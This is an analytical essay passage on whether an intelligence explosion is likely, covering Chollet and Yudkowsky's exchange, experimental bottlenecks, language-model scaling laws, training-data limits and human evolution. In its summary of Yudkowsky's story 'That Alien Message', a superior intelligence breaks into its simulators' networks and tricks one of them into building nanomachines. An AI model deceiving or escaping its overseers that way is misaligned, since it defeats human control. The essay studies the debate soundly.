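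Loosemore and Goertzel (2012), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, give the fullest answer to objections of this kind. Both worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. They define the explosion as a rise from the human level, which they call 1H, to 100H or 1,000H, where machines make discoveries 100 or 1,000 times as fast as people do now. It begins when a well-qualified AGI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory", so the time spent educating that AGI doesn't count as part of the explosion. They defend this by pointing out that the owner of one expert machine can copy it into a whole research community.

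They then go through a list of possible bottlenecks that Anders Sandberg had drawn up:

- *Money.* Governments and companies would pour money into a machine that had reached the human level.
- *Software.* If better software proves too complicated, the AGI can leave its software alone and run on faster hardware.
- *Hardware.* If each AGI needs a supercomputer, there might be hundreds of copies at first and not millions, but falling prices would remove this limit.
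- *Bandwidth and the speed of light.* Nerve signals are so slow that electronics could run a thousand times faster before either mattered much.

Loosemore and Goertzel concede more about experiments. Some may be impossible to speed up by dividing the work, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. But they suspect that many experiments are slow only because nobody has thought of a faster way to get the same information. Instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, an AGI might devise a set of tiny experiments that answer the same question.

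They support this with an argument from coincidence. Laboratories today are short of good scientists. If experiments were also running as fast as nature allows, science would have hit two unrelated limits at once, which is unlikely. So more or cleverer scientists would find ways to speed experiments up. They add that companies complain about the cost of researchers, not that nature is too slow.

Drug companies do complain, however, and with reason, since a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. The argument from coincidence does make it likely that experiments can go faster than they do now. It gives no idea how much faster, and small remainders matter. If a share w of a project's time goes on waiting for the world, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

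1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If 10% of the project's time is spent waiting, thinking 1,000 times faster makes the project go about 10 times faster. With 1% it goes 91 times faster, and with 0.1% about 500 times. To make discoveries at close to 1,000H, an AGI would have to remove almost all the waiting. Loosemore and Goertzel seem to know this. They claim that a 1,000H machine might bring a thousand years of science in one year, provided that experiments don't become a significant limit, but that condition is the point in dispute.

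### Chollet's case against a brain in a jar

In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, the creator of the neural network tool Keras, objected to the picture of intelligence as a "brain in jar" that engineers can improve without changing anything around it. Yudkowsky responded to the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute).

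*Intelligence is specialised.* Chollet argued that no general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He wrote that human intelligence is specialised for being human, as an octopus's is for being an octopus, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.

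Yudkowsky answered that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, and almost all of those are random noise. In a world with patterns, some methods of learning are plainly more general than others. Take a coin that may be biased. One method always predicts heads with probability 0.73, and it does well only if that happens to be the coin's bias. Another uses Laplace's rule, which says that after M heads and N tails the probability of heads is

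(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

This rule works for a coin with any bias after enough flips, but it would not detect a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which a person would notice. People are more general learners than this rule or octopuses, and they have walked on the Moon even though the human brain did not evolve for it. Other learners could be more general than people.

This seems a good answer to the theorem. A weaker form of Chollet's point about bodies still holds, because the more general method has to see some flips before it does as well as the specialised one. Yudkowsky accepted that a learner needs some experience, but he denied that the amount must therefore be large, or that an AI would take three decades rather than three days to learn to use an octopus's body.

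Chollet argued that a brain achieves little without an upbringing. His examples were children who grew up in the wild and never learned to speak, and a gifted person of 10,000 years ago who had no books and knew perhaps 5,000 words. He concluded that a superhuman AI in a human body in the modern world would probably do no better than a smart person.

Yudkowsky replied that human brains depend on an upbringing because children have always had one. Evolution therefore didn't select for brains that could manage without one, and their absence doesn't show that they are impossible. His main example was Go, which human masters learn from centuries of recorded games and from stronger players. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best of them, also started from records of human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself for three days, and far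 surpassed human play. Yudkowsky saw no reason why a more general system couldn't overtake people in the same way at reasoning or science, and challenged Chollet to say what the relevant difference was.

The rules of Go tell a computer exactly what follows from each move and who has won, so AlphaGo Zero could play nearly five million games against itself in three days. It still needed experience, but it got far more than any human player has, and at a speed no laboratory or school can match. This is excellent evidence that a machine can gain experience quickly, but only in subjects that people can turn into something like a game.

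In Chollet's view, most human ability lies in civilisation, and brains are modules in a larger system of books, tools, institutions and other people. People with exceptional IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world, because their surroundings limit what they can do. Getting near human-level AI took billions of people thousands of years, so he concludes that one such AI could not design its successor alone, just as one person could not.

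Yudkowsky replied that the differences between people are tiny compared with the differences between possible minds, so the career of the cleverest human sets no limit for machines. He also doubted that large groups make good use of their brains. In 1999 Kasparov beat a team of thousands who chose their moves in an online forum with advice from four strong players. (Kasparov had learned from the same chess books as his opponents, so the match shows how badly groups coordinate more than it shows what one mind can do without a culture.)

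Chollet's picture of civilisation also supports the other side more than he acknowledged. If most human ability is stored in books, software and databases, a machine can read it. Yudkowsky asked, "It can't eat the Internet?" Developers have since trained language models on large parts of the internet, with results that few people expected in 2017, though this training can't give the models what nobody wrote down.

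*Bottlenecks hold back self-improvement.* Chollet observed that many systems, including science, already improve themselves without growing explosively. Physics made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as in the fifty years before, though the later period had far more physicists. He argued that as one part of a system improves, other parts hold the system back.

In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky broadly accepted the point about recent science and attributed it to bureaucracy and the need to teach every new scientist from scratch. He disputed the general claim by citing the world economy, which has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks. It has, but an economy that grows by 3% a year takes 23 years to double, which is too slow to call an explosion.

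He also imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster, but who had computers running at today's speed and could do no new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that progress might be only 50 times faster, since the researchers would still have to wait for their programs to run, even after choosing smaller ones. By the formula above, a factor of 50 means that researchers originally spent about 2% of their working time waiting. That factor would refute Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design, but it would also mean that the researchers had lost 95% of their advantage to waiting.

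### How much an ideal reasoner could infer

If a much better learner needs much less data, experiments matter less than Kelly and Chollet think. Yudkowsky made this case in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars brighten and dim, one per second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. The signal stops after a month and a half, having delivered 4,194,304 bits, about as much as a small digital photograph. People work out that it is a picture, and physicists spend ten years developing theories of the universe it came from. Then a second picture arrives. The senders, who are slow and not very intelligent, live in a universe that is running ours as a simulation. Three of their days give humanity half a billion years to study them, get into their computer networks and trick one of them into mixing proteins that build nanomachines.

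Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his observations. In theory, one bit of data can on average rule out half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so a few million bits could pick out one theory from an enormous number. He concluded that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have considered general relativity a serious candidate by the third frame, though perhaps not its favourite.

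Part of this is well supported. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly from Newton's predictions, but no one explained the drift until Einstein did in 1915. For those 56 years, scientists had the data but lacked the idea that explained it. A faster and better thinker would have found it sooner, and today's journals surely contain other data that no one has yet explained.

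The apple example is less convincing. General relativity and Newton's theory differ by roughly a nanometre over a fall of one metre, while one pixel of a webcam image covers perhaps a millimetre. The frames therefore contain almost no evidence that could favour relativity, and Yudkowsky grants that a bit carries no information about anything with which it is uncorrelated. A reasoner could include relativity among its hypotheses, but it would need other evidence to choose it. His limit also comes from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every computable explanation and favours simple ones, but that no real computer can carry out.

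The physicists in the story have to wait as well. After the first picture they have two main theories, and a planet of geniuses doesn't settle which is right in ten years of thought. The first 128 bits of the second picture settle it, and the third picture forces them to revise the winning theory. Thinking gives them good candidate theories and lets them learn more from each new picture, but it doesn't make the next picture come sooner. At the end they escape the wait by getting control of laboratories on the other side, and Kelly would ask how long it took them to get their first nanomachine right.

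*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016), who argue that a complicated environment limits how well anyone can predict it, and so limits intelligence. The standard example is weather, where small measurement errors grow so fast that even a much cleverer forecaster with the same instruments would soon be guessing.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

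In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that intelligence is not a single quantity, although both sides have so far talked as if it were. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are enormously many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to count or weigh them, so one formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56 and an equally reasonable one a very different number. Kelly came to a similar view in a later article, from which New Savanna (2022) quotes the line "there is no ladder of intelligence".

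An intelligence explosion is usually drawn as a curve of intelligence over time. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially without a single scale to measure it on. They expect AI to remain "strange", brilliant at some tasks and bad at others that people find easy. A silly mistake or a high IQ score therefore doesn't prove how capable a system is at other tasks.

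Defenders of the intelligence explosion had partly anticipated this objection. Loosemore and Goertzel acknowledged that no precise measure of general intelligence extends beyond humans, but thought an everyday understanding was enough. Yudkowsky argued more bluntly that humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and that anyone who dislikes calling this an intelligence gap can call it something else.

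They are right that some comparisons need no scale. Suppose system A scores 60 in programming and 40 in vision, and system B scores 80 and 50. B is ahead however the two subjects are weighted. But if system C scores 90 and 30, it beats B only if programming counts for more than two thirds of the total, and we can't tell from the systems whether it should. Comparing people with current AI models is more like comparing B with C, because each is better at some things.

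"Compute scales into intelligence" has a definite meaning once someone names the test. It can mean that error in predicting text falls as training compute rises, or that a model's score on a fixed set of tasks goes up. It can also mean that more compute makes a model better at nearly everything, which doesn't require weighting some abilities against others. But "ten times the compute gives ten times the intelligence" means nothing without units, and the choice of units can determine whether there seems to be an intelligence explosion. The best models' scores on Epoch AI's index have risen roughly linearly, while the time horizons of largely the same models on METR's tasks have grown exponentially.

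The explosion argument can still hold if its defenders measure something that has units, such as how long a given research project takes. Loosemore and Goertzel partly do this when they describe making discoveries 1,000 times as fast. But Kelly's objection applies directly to claims about the rate of discovery, while a claim about intelligence in the abstract could avoid it.

### Which experience cannot be hurried

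If the owner of the biased coin flips it once a day and lets nobody else touch it, Laplace's rule takes 200 days to give the bias to within about three percentage points. A superintelligence that had only the flips to go on could hardly do better, because the number of flips limits how precise any estimate can be, so it would have to wait about as long.

It would look for a workaround. It might find old records of the coin, persuade the owners of a hundred identical coins to flip theirs as well, or measure the coin's shape and simulate the flips. To show that experience can't be sped up, the critics have to show that no such workaround exists for a particular subject.

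If Turing, Pinker and Dreyfus are right, a machine has to learn, and may need a teacher, a test or a body to learn from, but none of them tries to show how long that takes. Chollet's examples of the octopus and of children raised in the wild don't show it either. His argument from bottlenecks is about speed, but his main evidence is the record of human science, and human scientists can't copy what they know into each other's heads.

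Kelly makes the best case for the stronger claim, but it holds only for some subjects. Nobody can observe a drug's ten-year effects in two years, though a reliable early sign of them could be used instead. A new particle collider takes years to build, however good the plans. In such fields, faster thinking lets slow projects start sooner and may reduce how many are needed, by making better use of each result. In mathematics, programming and much AI research, the wait is mostly for a computer to finish. Kelly's argument is therefore weakest for AI research, the kind of research on which an intelligence explosion most depends.

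## How learning turns compute into capability

The usual view in AI laboratories is that the hardware forecasters and their critics each described half of the same process, in which a training program uses compute to turn data into abilities. Faster machines matter because they can learn more, but as the critics said, they need something to learn from. The dispute is then over how much another unit of compute improves a model and how far compute can make up for missing data. Since 2020 researchers have measured both, at least for language models.

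### The bitter lesson

The best-known case for this view is *The Bitter Lesson* by Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning. He reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, "and by a large margin".

His explanation is that researchers plan for the computers they have. In a project lasting a few years, the surest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the subject. This helps at once, and researchers find it satisfying. Meanwhile the cost of computing keeps falling exponentially, and before long someone with a simpler method and far more compute does better. By then the built-in knowledge may be a handicap, because it has made the program too complicated to benefit from a faster machine.

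Sutton gave four examples:

- *Chess.* The program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, working through enormous numbers of moves and replies. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to program human understanding of the game, and Sutton recalls that they "were not good losers".
- *Go.* The same thing happened 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.
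- *Speech recognition.* In the 1970s DARPA, the American military's research agency, sponsored a competition. Programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more computation.
- *Vision.* Researchers used to write programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes. Neural networks that learn for themselves what to look for have replaced them.

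Rich Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much compute they get. In the 1990s, Hans Moravec had already noticed a shift towards learning.

The examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision are good evidence about which methods work best when compute is plentiful. They are weaker evidence that compute alone is enough, because the programs also had plenty of data. The rules of chess and Go can generate as many positions as needed, and people had already recorded the speech and taken the photographs. Some of the programs also used human knowledge. Chess experts helped tune how Deep Blue scored positions, and vision networks have a built-in assumption that an object looks much the same anywhere in a picture.

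Sutton wanted machines that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Language models only partly fit his lesson. They use a very general learning method with enormous amounts of compute, but in pretraining they mostly learn what people have already discovered and written down.

### Scaling laws

Sutton didn't say how much better a system gets with more compute, but a year later a group mostly at OpenAI measured this for language models. They used a number called the loss, which is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token, out of tens of thousands of possible ones.

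Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, varied the size of the model from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and the training data from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The loss fell along a smooth curve, a power law:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

By this rule, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. The returns are small but very regular. The shape of the network hardly mattered, so a developer could use cheap experiments to estimate how well an expensive model would perform. This predictability helped justify spending far more on training.

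The power law held only as long as developers enlarged the model and the training data together. If they held one fixed while the other grew, the returns diminished. A model eight times larger needed about five times as much data to avoid a penalty. Even the paper that started the race for bigger models therefore didn't claim that compute alone was enough.

Kaplan and colleagues thought that training data could grow more slowly than model size, because they found that larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. For a tenfold increase in compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on slightly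 fewer tokens than either.

### Gopher against Chinchilla

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) found that this advice was wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute and varied the model size. The lowest loss came at an intermediate size, because small models had reached the limit of their capacity and large ones ran out of compute before they had trained on enough text. As the compute budget grew, the best model size and the best number of tokens grew at about the same rate, so ten times the compute should go towards a model about three times larger, trained on about three times as much text.

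The disagreement came partly from the schedule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. A training program makes large adjustments at first and smaller ones later, and a model does best when this schedule ends as the data runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every model and took some measurements partway through, when the adjustments were still large. This made training on less data look less effective than it was. Many of their models were also very small, and the trend bends slightly as models grow.

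Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their result on a large model. They calculated that the best model size for Gopher's compute was 40 to 70 billion parameters, so they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
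| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (facts, answered from memory after five examples) | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. It also needed much less compute for inference, because it had fewer parameters.

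The comparison has some weaknesses. Chinchilla used a slightly different mix of texts and an improved method of adjusting parameters. Because it was trained on over four times as much data, it was also more likely to have seen some test passages in training, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to tests of text prediction. There were only two models of this size to compare. Still, the differences on MMLU and BIG-bench are large, and the amount of data is by far the most likely reason that the same compute produced different capability.

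### What missing data costs

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results, with N for parameters and D for tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the floor that even a perfect predictor would reach, since nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next. The middle term is the cost of having a finite model, and the last is the cost of having finite data. For Chinchilla this gives

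1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

If the model could grow without limit while the text stayed the same, the middle term would vanish and the loss would be about 1.85. If the model and the text both grew tenfold, which takes 100 times the compute, the loss would be about 1.81. By this formula, a hundredfold increase in compute with more data lowers the loss more than infinite compute without more data. This seems to strongly support the view that data is the real limit.

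The fit was faulty, though. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, became suspicious because the reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original measurements were unpublished, so they recovered 240 of them from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the paper's charts. The reported formula fitted these points badly. One of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The refitted formula is

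loss = 1.82 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2085.4/D^0.366

| | Original fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Unlimited parameters, same tokens | 1.853 | 1.892 |
| Ten times the parameters and tokens | 1.814 | 1.886 |

The advantage of more data shrinks from 0.039 to 0.006, which is too small to mean much when the floor alone is uncertain by about 0.03. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives another fit, with a floor of about 1.9, which reverses the order of the last two cases by a small margin. That fit used only runs with less than 10^21 FLOP, hundreds of times smaller than Chinchilla's, so it is a poor guide to large models. But any argument from these formulas that data is the tighter limit relies on constants that are still unsettled.

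The refit still supports the main recommendation. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original formula implied about 70.

The refit also gives a rough estimate of how much extra compute could make up for having less data. To match Chinchilla's loss with only Gopher's 300 billion tokens, a developer would need a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute. Many developers would accept that increase. But the compute required rises steeply as the number of tokens falls, and below about 190 billion tokens no model of any size would match Chinchilla. These figures extend the formula well beyond the models it was fitted to, and they assume that the model reads each token once.

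### Getting more out of the same text

The obvious way to use spare compute is to train on the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models to measure how much this helps (*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, 2023). In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on four passes over 44 billion tokens, and another of the same size on one pass over 178 billion tokens. The repeated-data model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

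They described the results with a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of repetitions after the first reading,

effective tokens = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Four readings of a text are worth 3.7 times as much as one, close to the four times that an equal amount of fresh text would give. Sixteen readings are worth about 10.5 times as much as one, and the value approaches a limit of 16 times however often the text is repeated.

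Too much repetition can make a model overfit, which means it begins to memorise the training text and gets worse at predicting other text. The formula leaves this out, and it greatly overestimated the performance of a model trained on the same text 44 times.

The rest of the paper's data shows how much a developer can gain by using more compute on a small dataset. With 100 million tokens, the best models were 20 to 60 times larger than the Chinchilla rule recommends and were trained on the text 20 to 60 times over. This cut the loss by more than half but took about 7,000 times the compute. A developer who could find more text would do far better to use the compute on that, but Muennighoff and colleagues point out that filtering a large web collection leaves about 100 million tokens in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian.

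The limit of 16 applies to a particular way of training. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go on a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With standard methods, larger models and more passes over the data eventually led to overfitting, and the best loss was 3.75. They then made two changes.

The researchers strengthened weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so the network tends to keep only patterns that recur in the text. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, performance kept improving as models grew, and extrapolating the trend gave a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

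They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Models that start from different random parameters may learn different patterns, so together they can capture more patterns than any one of them. With both changes, the projected limit was 3.17. Standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match it.

That figure is for infinitely many models of infinite size. The best result Kim and colleagues obtained, using five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. It took thousands of times as much compute as would be used for 200 million tokens under the Chinchilla rule. However, much of the gain can be kept in a small model. They used eight models to write extra training text for one new model, the same size as each of the eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

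They had similar success giving an existing model further training in mathematics. Eight copies trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion. About half of the improvement over ordinary training on the same 4 billion tokens came from better settings and repeated passes over the data, which suggests that the ordinary method was wasting much of its data.

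The main experiments used 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, a tiny amount by current standards. Kim and colleagues expect the saving to stay roughly the same at larger scales, though they call their trend lines noisy. Even if it does, a constant saving only delays the shortage of text. They cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year while web text grows 3%. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the compute requires twice the text, so a fivefold saving would cover about two and a half years of growth.

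### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate already accounts for text quality and for training on the same text more than once, so the gain from repetition can't be added again. If trends continue, developers will be training on all of this text sometime between 2026 and 2032. No newer estimate has replaced this one.

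The range of dates is wide partly because the stock is uncertain and partly because developers' choices vary. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would train a model of 15 trillion parameters, using about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. That is over 1,000 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, an increase that would take about five years if compute grew fourfold each year.

But few developers still follow the Chinchilla ratio, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute but doesn't account for the cost of running the model. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains that developers who expect many users do better with a smaller model trained on more text. Some use about 2,000 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model of only 150 billion parameters would need the whole stock of text, but training it would take a hundredth of the compute needed to train on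 the same text at the Chinchilla ratio.

Forecasts of this kind have missed before. Muennighoff and colleagues cite a 2022 prediction, from the first version of the same research, that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Progress did not obviously halt that year, and the researchers who made the prediction later revised their estimate.

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that compute is "effectively unbounded" and that data is the true limit. This is an overstatement, since chips, power and money are also limited, and compute can replace some data. The claim about data is more convincing for particular subjects and languages. Mathematics, medicine, good program code and most languages other than English have much less text than the total suggests, so a developer can run out of text in one of them long before using up the web as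 a whole.

Villalobos and colleagues argue that even when the text runs out, progress might continue through more efficient learning, text written by AI systems, and transfer from subjects with more data. There is some evidence for transfer. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding program code to ordinary text could help as much as doubling the text, even on tests that involved no programming.

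### Lower loss and greater skill

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, but people pay for what a model can do. Those who doubt the laws' importance argue that a smooth loss curve gives little idea of what a model will be able to do.

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular skill. Suppose that one token in a thousand can be predicted only by solving an arithmetic problem. A model that raises the probability it gives those tokens from 1% to 90% has learned arithmetic, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045. The loss could fall by the same amount if the model got slightly better at predicting the wording of cookie notices.

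On average, loss is still a useful guide to capability. By the original formula, Chinchilla's loss was only about 0.06 lower than Gopher's, but its average score was 7.6 points higher on MMLU and 10.7 points higher on BIG-bench. Kim and colleagues chose their training methods by loss alone and looked at other tests only at the end. The models with lower loss also made fewer errors on those tests, and their best combination of models beat the best standard model by about 9% on average.

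The amount of improvement is hard to predict. In 2021, 73 experienced forecasters estimated that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% a year later. Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022. The formula for its loss would not have helped the forecasters much, because it does not include exam performance. They also could not have used it to predict that Chinchilla would do worse than Gopher in formal logic.

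Developers can use scaling laws to predict fairly accurately how much better the next model will be at predicting text, but not whether it will be able to do a researcher's job. This is a serious limitation for the argument about an intelligence explosion.

### Whether scaling is enough

Other critics accept that larger models gain skill but expect the gains to stop below human ability or not far above it. In 2023, Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argued that the knowledge in a text matters, not the number of tokens. A physics student might reach the limits of what is known after 20 textbooks, and another 180 would teach her little. AI systems might likewise level off near human performance on many tasks once they have learned what people know. To go further, they would have to experiment, as Edison did when he tried 1,600 materials for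 his light bulb.

The comparison shows a weakness in counting tokens, since ten times the text may contain much less than ten times the knowledge. It is a less convincing reason to expect a limit near the human level. No physicist has also read everything in chemistry, medicine and law, and a system that has might notice connections that no person has read widely enough to see. Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. A scientist writing a paper only has to report an experiment's result, while a model has to work out the result to predict the sentence that reports it.

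Two of the best-known researchers in the field doubt that larger language models will be enough. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a survey of the sceptics, quotes Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." LeCun thinks that predicting the next word is the wrong way to learn about the world. He wants systems that watch what happens and predict it in outline, ignoring details such as the exact colour of each pixel. He also wants systems that act and learn from the results. A robot using an early version of this approach followed commands to move objects it had never seen before.

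Driving illustrates the problem that worries him and other sceptics. The article's author learned to drive with 50 hours of supervised practice, perhaps 1,500 miles. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, and billions more in simulation. The comparison leaves out the 16 years or so that a teenager has already spent learning to see and move. Still, a factor of more than 100,000 is hard to explain away. Larger models are more sample-efficient, but nothing in the scaling laws suggests that size alone will close a gap like that.

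Ilya Sutskever's objection is milder. He helped start the race for larger models in 2012 with the image-recognition network AlexNet, and later co-founded OpenAI. He describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. Now, he says, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He still expects compute to matter, but thinks the next large improvement will need a new idea about how to use it.

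Neither LeCun nor Sutskever disputes Sutton's lesson. LeCun's systems would also learn by general methods and use a great deal of compute. They disagree with the laboratories about whether today's approach is the right one to scale up.

The laboratories' main reply is that models keep getting better. According to Transformer, there is little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at a steady rate since 2024. This is a good reply to anyone who expected progress to have stopped by now, but a weaker one to Sutskever, because over the same period developers also changed their methods and put much more compute into reinforcement learning. If larger pretraining runs had stopped helping in 2025 and the newer methods had made up the difference, the index would look much the same.

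## Bigger brains or accumulated culture in human history

Scaling laws cover only a few years of language models. Both sides of the debate also appeal to the human species, the only known general intelligence to have transformed the world. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago. Human brains are now three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and people build nuclear reactors while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. If better brains explain the difference, a moderate improvement in a machine might also have an enormous effect, but if accumulated knowledge explains it, a better machine would still have to acquire that knowledge.

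### The argument from brains

Yudkowsky's case for bigger brains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) starts with the energy brains use. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19%, and more thinking brought little benefit, brains would shrink and the energy would go to the immune system or something else. Instead, the brains of hominids (here, humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) grew. Yudkowsky infers that as brains became better organised, extra brain tissue became more useful.

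Yudkowsky gives most of the credit to the brain's organisation, which he calls its algorithms. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a brain four times larger had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early upright hominid, into a human, the change would probably have happened much sooner. Even with the better algorithms, brains needed to grow only about fourfold in five million years. He therefore rejects the idea that each step up in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware.

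The rest of the argument is about pace. In its simplest form, a mind's intelligence I depends on the total effort E spent on improving it:

I = E^a

Evolution supplied the effort from outside, at a roughly steady rate. A mind that improves itself supplies effort in proportion to its own intelligence, so E grows at the rate I. Intelligence then grows exponentially if a is 1, faster than exponentially if a is above 1, and linearly if a is 1/2. Yudkowsky thinks the fossil evidence supports a value of 1 or somewhat more. By his rough dates, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and only 1.8 million from there to *Homo sapiens*, so progress doesn't seem to have become ten times harder at each stage. He adds that if returns had diminished sharply, other species would have had time to catch up.

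Fossils are weak evidence for this. They record skull size, and Yudkowsky admits he isn't being rigorous when he infers intelligence from tools, campfires and throat shapes. Selection for intelligence may also have become much stronger as hominids came to depend on it, rather than staying steady. He answers that human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, and that complex designs have to evolve one step after another, however strong the selection. That limits how much an increase in selection could have helped, but doesn't give a value for a. The absence of rivals is weak evidence too, since Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours and survived until about 40,000 years ago.

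The hominid case is even weaker evidence that size alone is enough. Under the Chinchilla rule, making a model four times larger takes 16 times the training compute, which developers can add in about two years at recent rates of growth. GPT-3 has more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and was far more capable, but the gap between them was much smaller than the one between apes and people.

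### The argument from culture

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that people are probably smarter than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, but argue that no one is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even a single habitat. On King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, winter months average −25 to −35 °C. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, lived there by making layered caribou-skin clothing, spearing seals at their breathing holes, and strengthening short bows with sinew because they had no suitable wood for long ones.

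In 1846 ice trapped the ships of Sir John Franklin's expedition near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. The expedition was the best-equipped in the history of British polar exploration and carried a large library. The crew had two years to learn to live off the island, and all of them died. Half a century later the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters in the same place, learned from the Netsilik how to hunt seals and make skin clothing, and then completed the Northwest Passage.

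Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed in a place where people hunted in small groups, so ignorance may not have been the only reason they starved. The Polar Inuit of Greenland are a better test of what lost knowledge does to a group. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members. The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears and bows, but for 40 years they couldn't make them, and their numbers fell. Then a group from Baffin Island arrived with the lost tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population grew again.

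These examples, like Chollet's of children who grew up in the wild, compare people with much the same brains. They show how much knowledge matters when brains don't differ, but not what a much better brain would have achieved in Franklin's position. Culture also doesn't explain the whole difference between humans and chimpanzees, since a chimpanzee who spent two winters with the Netsilik would not have learned to build a kayak.

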